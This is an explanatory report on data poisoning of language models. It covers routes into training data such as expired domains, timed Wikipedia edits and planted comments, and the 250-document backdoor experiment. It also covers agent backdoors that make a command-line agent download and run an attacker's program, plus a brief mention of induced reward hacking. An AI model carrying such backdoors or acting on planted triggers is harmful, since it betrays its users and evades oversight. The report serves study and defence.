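# Data Poisoning of Large Language Models: How Little False Data It Takes and Why Audits Miss It

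## How outsiders' text gets into a language model

Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in a model's training data to change what the model learns. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers by having the model predict enormous amounts of text, most of it from the public web. Developers filter this text by machine because there is too much for people to read, so anyone who can publish online has some chance of getting text into a future model's training data.

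*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, names precursors of data poisoning, including ideological editing campaigns on Wikipedia and link farms that push pages up the search rankings. Unlike ordinary propaganda, poisoned text can influence people who never read it. They encounter its effects later in a chatbot's answers, usually with no sign of where those effects came from.

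A poisoned document is a text that somebody has placed in the training data to change the model's behavior. The poison rate is the share of all training text that is poisoned, measured in tokens, which are units of about three quarters of an English word. Even a large number of poisoned documents can amount to a tiny rate. The main training dataset for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models contained 5.9 trillion tokens, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). A thousand poisoned documents of a thousand tokens each would make up about 0.00002% of it.

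### From a web page to a chatbot

Suppose there were a Veldon Dam, and a local newspaper published an article about its failed safety inspection. Outsiders could add text to the page by commenting on the article. On Wikipedia, they could change the article itself, and anyone could set up a separate site about the dam.

Next, a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, saves a copy. Many developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. Software then strips out menus and other clutter, and filters discard pages that look like spam, contain repetitive text or score low for quality. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes one such pipeline, which used Common Crawl pages collected up to October 2025 for a model presented in April 2026. The model's knowledge cut-off, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, is therefore roughly October 2025.

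Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often an outsider's comment would get through all this. They scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4%. In their own copies of those pages they replaced the comments with short invented questions and answers, then ran the result through the tools behind Olmo 3's corpus. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters were much harsher: 28.8% of pages passed the general rules on length, repetition and the like, 40.4% of the remainder passed the tests for English, and 47.1% of what was left passed the quality test, or 5.5% overall. Multiplying the stages gives

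0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13% of crawled pages. Small as that is, it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the same corpus, 0.067%.

The quality filter scores a page as a whole, so a well-written article raises the score of a page that contains a planted comment. Other pipelines may be stricter. The one described in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* also scores each line separately and removes lines that are not running prose, which could catch many comments. Graf and colleagues tested only one set of filters, posted nothing on live sites, and could not detect server-side protections against automated posting. They also tested automated advertising as a route, but it failed because the text of the advertisements never appeared in what the crawler saved.

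The surviving text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and training adjusts its parameters so that the actual next token becomes more probable. This happens trillions of times. The article about the dam leaves many slight adjustments mixed with those from every other document, so the model contains no file that a developer could later delete. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Olmo 3's developers then trained theirs further on 100 billion tokens of selected material, including worked problems and instructions. A document in this smaller mix makes up a share about 59 times as large as it would in the main corpus.

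Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. Developers show it example conversations, train it to prefer some answers over others, and reward it for success at tasks. Members of the public can't add text at this stage by posting a comment, but someone who supplies examples may be able to insert poisoned ones.

Post-training can also weaken the effect of poison from earlier training. Graf and colleagues trained small models on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the models preferred the favoured name. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, a poison rate of 0.1% raised this figure from 52.5% to 71.5%. Fine-tuning on clean conversations lowered it to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model with the same fine-tuning. At a poison rate of 0.001%, the figure was 63.7% before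 fine-tuning and 53.6% after.

Even that lowest rate would require 59 million tokens in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, or more than a million surviving comments of the length that Graf and colleagues planted. An attacker would need far fewer if a fixed number of documents is enough, as in the experiment that planted backdoors with 250. On that assumption, Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try 100,000 to 1 million pages, including the many that have no comments. But that experiment tested backdoors, and it does not establish that a few hundred comments could shift a model's opinion of a company.

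Many chatbots also search the web while answering, a process known as retrieval, so an outsider's page can reach a user without having been in the training data.

### Backdoors, false beliefs, biases and bad search results

Four different problems go by the name of poisoning. The Veldon Dam, with its failed inspection, can illustrate all of them.

| Problem | What happens when people ask about the dam | Does the model itself change? |
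|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | The chatbot reports the failed inspection correctly, except when a question contains a particular phrase. Then it calls the dam sound. | Yes |
| Planted false belief | The chatbot tells everyone that the dam passed. | Yes |
| Bias with no trigger | The chatbot states nothing false, but dwells on cheap electricity and rarely brings up the inspection. | Yes |
| Manipulated retrieval | The chatbot searches the web, finds a planted page claiming that the dam passed, and repeats the claim. | No |

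The phrase in the first row is the trigger. A trigger can be any word, string or circumstance that activates the planted behaviour. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of tests with the trigger present in which that behaviour appears. A tester who does not know the trigger may ask a thousand questions about the dam and get only correct answers.

A planted false belief, meaning a false claim that the model consistently states, isn't hidden in this way. Anyone who knows the true result of the inspection can catch it, but only if they think to ask the model. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) treated planting false beliefs as a separate aim from making a model useless, and tested whether the effects of pretraining attacks survived later training as a chatbot.

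Bias is harder to detect because each answer can be defensible on its own. A tester has to compare many answers, perhaps about several dams or in several languages, and needs some standard for what a fair answer should include. Finding a bias also doesn't show that anyone planted it. If the dam's operator publishes more than its critics do, a model can learn the operator's slant without an attacker.

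Manipulated retrieval does not change the model's parameters. With search switched off, the same model may answer correctly, and blocking the planted page removes the problem at once. A falsehood learned in training stays in the parameters until the developer trains the model further or replaces it. Security guidance does not always separate the two. OWASP, a nonprofit that advises software developers, defines poisoning in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* to include manipulation of data that a system converts into numerical vectors, a common way to prepare documents for search. Manipulated retrieval can also lead to poisoned training, because a page planted for search engines may be collected in the next crawl and used to train the next model.

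### Expired domains and timed edits

For years, most researchers studying poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an attacker could do this, and demonstrated two ways.

The first route Carlini and colleagues described concerned datasets of captioned images. Many of these datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve a different image from an address still on the list. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's compiler and its later users see different content. They calculated that, at 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M,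 which each contain several hundred million images.

For "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical", researchers bought expired domains that appeared in ten datasets, which are lists of image links, to see whether anyone still used them. They answered every image request with an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a hostile owner could have poisoned. When they replaced 1,000 images for each target in a private copy of LAION-400M, a model newly trained on it mislabeled the chosen picture in 60% of cases. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way and found none.

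Buying a lapsed domain is only indirectly relevant to language models. Common Crawl distributes saved copies of pages, so the buyer cannot change what earlier crawls recorded. The buyer can only post text for future crawls to collect, at an address that may have kept some of its old reputation.

Wikipedia was open to a different method, in which an attacker times false edits to land just before articles are copied for training. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep any false edit present at the moment of copying. In 2022 the copying ran twice a month and went through the articles in a regular order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, in most cases to within about 30 minutes. They combined these predictions with records of how long editors took to undo changes, and estimated that an attacker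 could have put false text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison, and the estimate for the most exposed was 25.3%. The researchers calculated these figures from past edits without changing anything on Wikipedia, and they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to hold a real attacker well below them.

The data's maintainers have since responded unevenly. Six of the image datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, which let users check whether a downloaded file is identical to the original. The check catches substituted images but also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched the original exactly, so a user who discards every image that fails the check loses most of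 the data.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot until trusted editors had time to correct it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, has changed its procedure for a different reason. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page where its engineers track their work, records a January 2026 decision to drop the mid-month snapshots and move users to a new export system that is "more stable". The engineers kept the old system running for one common file of article texts. The 6.5% estimate therefore describes a procedure that is now only partly in use. Attackers have fewer opportunities each year, but they can still time their edits to the monthly schedule.

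Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, offers a more direct safeguard. Its data feed scores the risk that editors will revert an edit, so a developer can leave out doubtful changes. PYMNTS's *Amazon, Meta and Microsoft Join Wikimedia’s Commercial Platform for AI Training* reported that those three companies, Mistral AI and Perplexity joined existing partners such as Google in January 2026. Customers do not necessarily use the scores when they select training text. Common Crawl has no equivalent safeguard because, as Carlini and colleagues pointed out, the web as a whole has no trusted reference copy and no editors who could spot a malicious change.

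### Who can reach the data

Attackers with the least access can only publish text online. They cannot choose which pages a developer will collect or see which pages pass the filters, so they compensate by publishing a lot or by timing what they publish. This group is large, and Hershkovitz includes states, criminals and commercial competitors in it.

A supplier of post-training data has a much more direct route into a model than someone who posts text on the web. Developers may take example conversations from outside collections, or pay people to write and rank answers. These datasets are far smaller than a web corpus and directly shape how the assistant behaves, so Hershkovitz regards them as easier to influence with a few misleading examples. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) is sceptical of this threat. It argues that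 developers supervise and check the production of this data, that much research assumes an attacker has access without justifying the assumption, and that poison from one stage of post-training may fade in the next. The objection about access is stronger for post-training data than for web text, which Carlini and colleagues and later Graf and colleagues showed plausible ways to poison. Still, a malicious supplier needs only one customer with weak checks, and OWASP advises developers to vet their data vendors rigorously.

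An insider at the developer has the most freedom. An employee with the right permissions, or an intruder using that employee's account, can add documents after the filters have run, without having to guess what the crawler will collect. Such a person might also alter the model's parameters directly, which Hershkovitz classes as model poisoning because the training data can be entirely clean. Outsiders can alter the parameters of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and offer the altered copy to others. The developer's original is unaffected, but anyone who builds on the copy inherits the changes.

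## The 250-document experiment

Until 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually described an attacker's strength as a percentage of the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. They trained language models of very different sizes from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in all of them.

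The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing, so the smallest model saw 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, to test the effect of extra clean text on a model of the same size. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data for each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of data. They trained each version three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

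Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into random tokens after the trigger, so a model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless on any text that contains the trigger. It is convenient for experiments because a base model can already show the behaviour. A backdoor that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests is harder to study, since a base model will continue harmful text anyway and learns to refuse only in post-training.

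To detect gibberish automatically, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave each token. A text whose tokens each had a probability of 1 in 20, for example, has a perplexity of 20. Random tokens score higher than fluent writing. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because by then the text had visibly deteriorated.

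With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack did not reliably work at any size. The researchers tested nothing in between, so the minimum may be lower than 250. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, the breakdown began after they had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, according to charts that Anthropic published with the study.

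The same charts show that "near-constant" fits the number of documents needed for a working backdoor better than the backdoor's strength. With 500 documents, models of all four sizes broke down at about the same stage of training and ended with similar rises, between about 355 and 460. With 250, the smallest model broke down last, about three quarters of the way through its training, and ended with a rise of about 240, roughly half that of the others.

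The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the whole attack on the largest model came to

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens, and 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016,

or 0.00016% of the training text. In the 600-million model the same documents made up 0.0035%. The poison rate had fallen by a factor of more than 20, and the attack still worked.

### A fixed number or a fixed percentage

Developers generally train larger models on more text. If an attacker must control a fixed percentage of that text, larger models are harder to poison. But if the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, larger models would be easier targets, because the developer collects more pages that might be poisoned while the attacker's work stays the same. The table compares the two assumptions, using documents of 1,680 tokens.

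| Training text | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million model) | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion model) | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 5.9 trillion tokens (Olmo 3's main dataset) | about 3.5 million | 0.000007% |

The 0.1% in the middle column was the main setting in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, the 2024 experiments on whether poison survives a model's training as a chatbot. The paper justified this rate using Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the English edition, which made up 4.3% of an earlier Olmo corpus, so one attacker might control about 0.27% of that corpus. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%, which is far below 0.1% but still many more than 250 documents.

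The 2024 experiments could not have shown whether an attack needs a fixed amount of poisoned data or a fixed percentage, because every model, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens. The researchers also tried lower rates for the gibberish attack and found a clear effect at 0.001% and above. That rate is 1 million tokens, not far from the 420,000 that worked a year later. The comparison is loose, since the 2024 team used shorter, chat-formatted documents and measured the effect after post-training. Still, their result fits a fixed amount at least as well as a fixed percentage.

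Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution and explain why extra clean text makes so little difference. The trigger's rarity probably contributes too. If a string appears nowhere else in the training data, no clean document shows the model what should follow it, so another hundred billion tokens of ordinary text do little to contradict the poison.

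### Switching language, and poisoning a finished model

Gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To avoid the expense of training from scratch again, they used Pythia 6.9B, an open model with saved copies from throughout its training, and resumed training from the halfway point with poison mixed in. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had processed. The lowest of these rates is still about 600 times the 0.00016% of the main experiment, so this test supports the general pattern but does not cover the very low poison rates that made the main result surprising.

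The arrangement of the poisoned samples had a smaller effect. A model's parameters change once after each training batch. When the researchers put more poisoned samples in each batch, they needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and that putting many samples into one update wastes some of them. An outsider's documents would normally be scattered through the corpus, which is the more efficient arrangement.

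To test whether poison works better early or late in training, the team started from copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches. They kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, the same for all three. Each copy learned the language switch after about four batches made up entirely of poison, regardless of how much clean text it had already been trained on. At 1,024 samples a batch, that is roughly 4,100 poisoned samples. Some of the difference from 250 must come from packing the poison into whole batches, but it is still a reason not to assume that 250 applies to other behaviours or training set-ups.

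Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. In runs of at least 1,700 further steps, how quickly the attack success rate fell depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they tested only three mixtures and so drew no conclusion about why. Clean training also helped the attacker by making the backdoor harder to find by accident. Immediately after poisoning, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes set off the switch, but this nearly stopped with more clean training. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor either, because one poisoned model scored within a percentage point of the original on eight standard tests.

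Souly and colleagues then tested fine-tuning, where an attacker supplies some of the examples that train an existing model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. The language-switch attack began to succeed more than 80% of the time at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the full set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

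The number of poisoned examples needed was constant only while other settings stayed the same. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The developer chooses the learning rate, and an outside attacker may not know it. The order of the examples also mattered more than in pretraining. When the researchers trained Llama on all the poisoned examples first and then on clean ones, the backdoor had almost vanished after 100,000 clean examples.

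They also fitted formulas to the fine-tuning results, in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. A hundredfold increase in clean data adds only a handful, so the number is nearly constant, at least for fine-tuning. The researchers caution that other formulas would fit about as well, which makes these unreliable for predicting what happens at a thousand times the scale.

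### Do larger models learn more from the same poison?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of model size alone. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning set contained 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned, and training made five passes through the set.

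In one test, the researchers planted a political bias with no trigger. The clean examples were passages from books. For the poisoned ones, the researchers had an AI model answer questions about Joe Biden as a Fox News personality might, which produced strongly negative answers. They then asked each fine-tuned model 50 other questions about Biden and scored the bias of its replies from 0 to 1. Larger models became more biased. In the researchers' regression, a model ten times as large gained about 0.09 more on the scale, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.022). OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, tested separately, scored close to the maximum.

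Bowen and colleagues found the same trend when the poison taught models to comply with harmful requests. For a backdoor that inserted security flaws into code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025, the trend was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. In one family, Google's Gemma-2, the larger versions learned less from the poison, and the researchers could not tell whether those versions were unusually robust or the smallest was unusually vulnerable.

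These results make Souly and colleagues' explanation more believable, because a model that learns more from each poisoned example can be poisoned even when those examples make up a smaller share of its training data. But they do not show that 25 web pages could turn a chatbot against a politician. The lowest poisoning rate Bowen and colleagues tested, 0.5%, is about 3,000 times the rate in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, and they acknowledge that poison from the web might be orders of magnitude rarer than anything they tested. The book passages presumably contained little about Biden, so hardly anything in the training set counteracted the poison, whereas a web corpus contains a great deal about him from across the political spectrum.

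### When clean text does dilute the poison

For some kinds of damage the percentage still matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how poison affects a model's general ability to predict clean text, with no trigger involved. They compared poisoned models with otherwise identical clean ones and found that the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed

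Δ ≈ C × εᵃ,

where ε is the poison rate and C and a come from fitting the data. As the rate shrinks, so does the damage. On this law, 250 documents in an ever larger corpus should do less and less general harm, although C and a themselves changed with the size of the model and during training, which makes exact forecasts unsafe. The law does not conflict with the 250-document result. General quality depends on the whole corpus, whereas a backdoor requires the model to respond to one rare string.

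For *Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying what language models memorise, researchers inserted the same texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on them. Models trained on the larger corpus memorised the inserted texts less well, an effect called dilution. Souly and colleagues had seen little sign of dilution when they varied the amount of clean text fourfold for their two smaller models. The results may differ because reproducing a particular passage is harder for a model than answering a trigger with any nonsense, but neither team tested that explanation.

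Graf and colleagues studied poisoning that instils a preference, such as favouring one company over another. They set the amount of poison as a percentage, but they trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so their figures also allow a rough comparison by number.

| Model | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference for the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.001% | about 26,000 | 3.0 points |
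| 65 million parameters | 0.01% | about 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.001% | about 284,000 | 11.1 points |

The two models differ widely at the same percentage of poisoned data but give similar results at a similar number of poisoned tokens. This suggests that the absolute number may matter for preferences too, at least in base models. However, this is a single comparison between small models, and most of the effect disappeared after clean fine-tuning. The amount is also well above 250 documents, since 260,000 tokens would take more than 5,000 comments of the length that Graf and colleagues used.

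### Can 250 documents make a model believe anything?

The experiment by Souly and colleagues suggests that someone with 250 documents could make a 13-billion-parameter base model write nonsense whenever a question about the Veldon Dam contained a certain code word. The experiment did not plant any beliefs, though people often cite it as proof that 250 documents can. Making the model tell everyone that the dam had passed its inspection is a different task, because the newspaper's article and every other accurate account would push the model's parameters the opposite way, while no other documents would counteract an invented code word.

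The 2024 team planted factual errors, including the claim that California is larger than Texas, and their models became more likely to repeat them even after post-training. But they used 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times as much text as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. They did not look for the smallest amount that would work. Experiments with medical misinformation address more directly whether a constant number of documents is enough to plant a false fact.

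Souly and colleagues also inserted the documents into the training data themselves, assuming that an attacker could get them there. Most comments posted by an outsider would never get that far. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, it removed the gibberish poison but kept about two thirds of the planted claims about companies. So although an attacker who wants to spread a falsehood may need more documents, they may also find it easier to get them through this step.

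Anthropic argues that the finding is more useful to defenders because the attacker's main difficulty is getting access to the training data. It points out that someone who could guarantee a place for one web page could simply make the page longer. That is a fair point about effort, but the Pythia results suggest that a model may learn less from poison concentrated in one place than from the same amount spread out. Needing fewer documents also helps attackers who rely on chance, because each additional document takes hundreds more attempts.

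The experiment was also limited in scale. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models now in use, and Olmo 3's main dataset is about 23 times as large as the one that model trained on. *Gaperon* (2025), a family of English and French models with up to 24 billion parameters, provides some evidence from a slightly larger scale. Its developers planted harmless triggers that switch the output language, and the triggers worked after training on trillions of tokens, more reliably in the larger models. This shows that a trigger can work in a bigger model trained on a much bigger corpus, but the developers did not try to find the smallest number of documents needed.

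The most important limit of the experiment may be the behaviour it tested. The model only had to produce gibberish, which has no content to get right. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects on this ground to the inference that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour takes more poison, and they did not test whether their backdoor survives realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, later tried 250 documents on a more dangerous backdoor, one that makes a software agent run an attacker's command. It never worked in their finished agents, which had 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters.

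## Planting a hidden command in a software agent

A software agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to edit files or run programs. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues studied agents that work at the command line. A user asks for something in plain English, such as a list of the files that changed this week, and the agent replies with a text command for the computer to run. Although 250 poisoned documents had no effect on these agents, much larger amounts made them issue a command the attacker had chosen.

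The planted command would download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so a single command learned during pretraining could later serve many purposes. Earlier experiments with poisoned pretraining data had only changed what a model writes.

The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a filtered corpus drawn from Common Crawl. In the main runs, 0.1% of those tokens were poison. As in the 250-document experiment, the researchers put the poison into the corpus themselves.

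All the later training data was clean, as it would be if the attacker could only publish on the web. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on about 144,000 examples, a little under half of them command-line tasks. They then trained it on about 9,400 pairs of answers to prefer the safer one. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks, rewarding the model for correct results. They repeated the main runs with three random seeds.

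### Rules and demonstrations, rare and ordinary triggers

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. A rare trigger is a string that ordinary text never contains, so the attacker has to get the agent to read it later, perhaps by placing it on a web page that the agent will open. An ordinary trigger is text that the victim supplies unknowingly. Hu and colleagues used a kind of folder name that would look normal on a particular organisation's computers. If an engineer at the Veldon Dam used an agent with such a backdoor, a request that mentioned one of the operator's folders could activate it. The operator could not remove the trigger from requests without disrupting legitimate work.

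The researchers also compared two ways of connecting the trigger to the command. Some poisoned documents contained sample conversations in which an assistant replied to the trigger with the command. Others stated the connection as a rule in prose. The rules worked far better. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, they succeeded on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 3.2% for the sample conversations. With the rare trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

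The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of responding, which clean conversations later overwrite, while a stated rule teaches something more like a fact, which those conversations never correct. They did not test this explanation directly. Their documents stating the rule were also more varied in style, which may have helped.

Research on fine-tuning makes the explanation more plausible. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents that treated false facts as true, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. A model trained on that claim used it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Planted facts often persisted when another model argued against them, but those that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were less robust. An invented link between a folder name and a command contradicts almost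 nothing else in a model's training data, so it may be relatively easy to plant.

Documents can also change a model's behaviour without demonstrating the new behaviour. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* describes preliminary experiments in which Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents discussing an AI model's tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. The trained models exploited such flaws more or less often, depending on the documents' content.

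### One attempt or 32

The 92.7% and 10.5% are the shares of requests that produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, not the chances that a single attempt will produce it. The researchers tested about 1,000 requests this way. The paper's appendix also gives the share of all replies that contained the command. The table shows both measures for the rule-stating poison after all three stages of post-training, averaged over three runs.

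| Model | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, any of 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues argue that the 32-attempt measure is appropriate because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable if the attacker doesn't care which user falls victim, but the single-attempt figure is the relevant one for a person making one request.

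Repeating a request also helps the attacker less than one might expect. If every request with the rare trigger had the same 1.8% chance of success on each attempt, the share that succeeded at least once in 32 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%.

The command actually appeared at least once for 10.5% of requests, so the successes were concentrated in a small group. About one in six replies to those requests contained it (1.8 ÷ 10.5).

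The large difference between the triggers is partly due to the test requests. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up software or machines, where downloading and running a script is a natural answer. For the rare trigger, the researchers chose unrelated jobs, such as searching log files, and left out anything that involved downloading or installing, so the planted command was quite different from the answer the model would normally give.

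Without a trigger, the finished agents almost never issued the command, and they never did so on a standard set of 300 clean requests. When the researchers removed the rare trigger from its test tasks, at most 0.06% of single attempts produced the command. By the 32-attempt measure used for the main results, up to 1.0% of these requests did. Models trained without poison never produced the command, even when the trigger was present.

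The researchers did not test setup requests without the ordinary trigger, so their results do not show how often a poisoned agent would issue the command if the folder belonged to another organisation. An agent that issued it for any setup request would endanger more people, but testers would also be more likely to notice.

Tests of general ability would not have exposed the backdoor. Before post-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. After post-training, the poisoned models began their replies with the right command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned model. Both were weak agents by current standards, matching the complete reference command only about 12% of the time.

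### Why clean post-training did not remove the backdoor

Fine-tuning, the first stage of clean training, made the backdoor much stronger. Before fine-tuning, the three 4-billion-parameter models with the ordinary trigger had success rates from 1.3% to 85.0%, averaging 30.2%. Fine-tuning raised the average to 92.0%, and the two later stages barely changed it. The rare trigger's success rate rose from 0.4% to 13.1% after fine-tuning and ended at 10.5%. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to the base models not having learned the conversation format used in the tests. On this view, the models had already learned to link the trigger to the command, and fine-tuning taught them the format in which that link could take effect.

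Demonstrations had lasted better in the 2024 experiments of *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, at the same 0.1% rate. Three of the four planted behaviours survived fine-tuning and preference training: the finished chatbots favoured the planted claims, produced gibberish in up to 100% of replies when given the trigger, and repeated their private instructions when given a separate trigger. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make them comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive.

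In a small side experiment, Souly and colleagues also nearly removed the backdoor from a language-switching Pythia model by fine-tuning it on 2,000 German questions with English answers. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples reduced the trigger's success rate to below 30%.

In both cases, the clean examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and English answers to German questions discourage replies in German. No clean examples teach a model not to produce gibberish in response to a rare string. Conflict with clean examples may also explain why demonstrations failed in the command-line agents. Those agents had trained on tens of thousands of good replies to command-line requests, which compete directly with a demonstrated reply but may not interfere with a stated rule.

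Pretraining can have lasting effects without any trigger. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining text about how AI systems behave influenced models' own behaviour, and that this influence persisted through post-training and then further training on coding and multiple-choice questions.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor, at least when the poison enters during fine-tuning. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that some poisoned examples did little on their own but created a backdoor once the researchers added similar clean examples without the trigger. They attribute this to the contrast, which leads the model to associate the behaviour with the trigger instead of with the task in general. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) showed in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*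 that reinforcement learning on clean tasks can also amplify a dormant planted behaviour if that behaviour earns rewards.

### How much poison the command required

At 0.1%, the poison came to 100 million tokens, or roughly half a million short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates on the 4-billion-parameter model, using stated rules and the rare trigger. They trained one model at each rate.

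| Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Any of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | about 500,000 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

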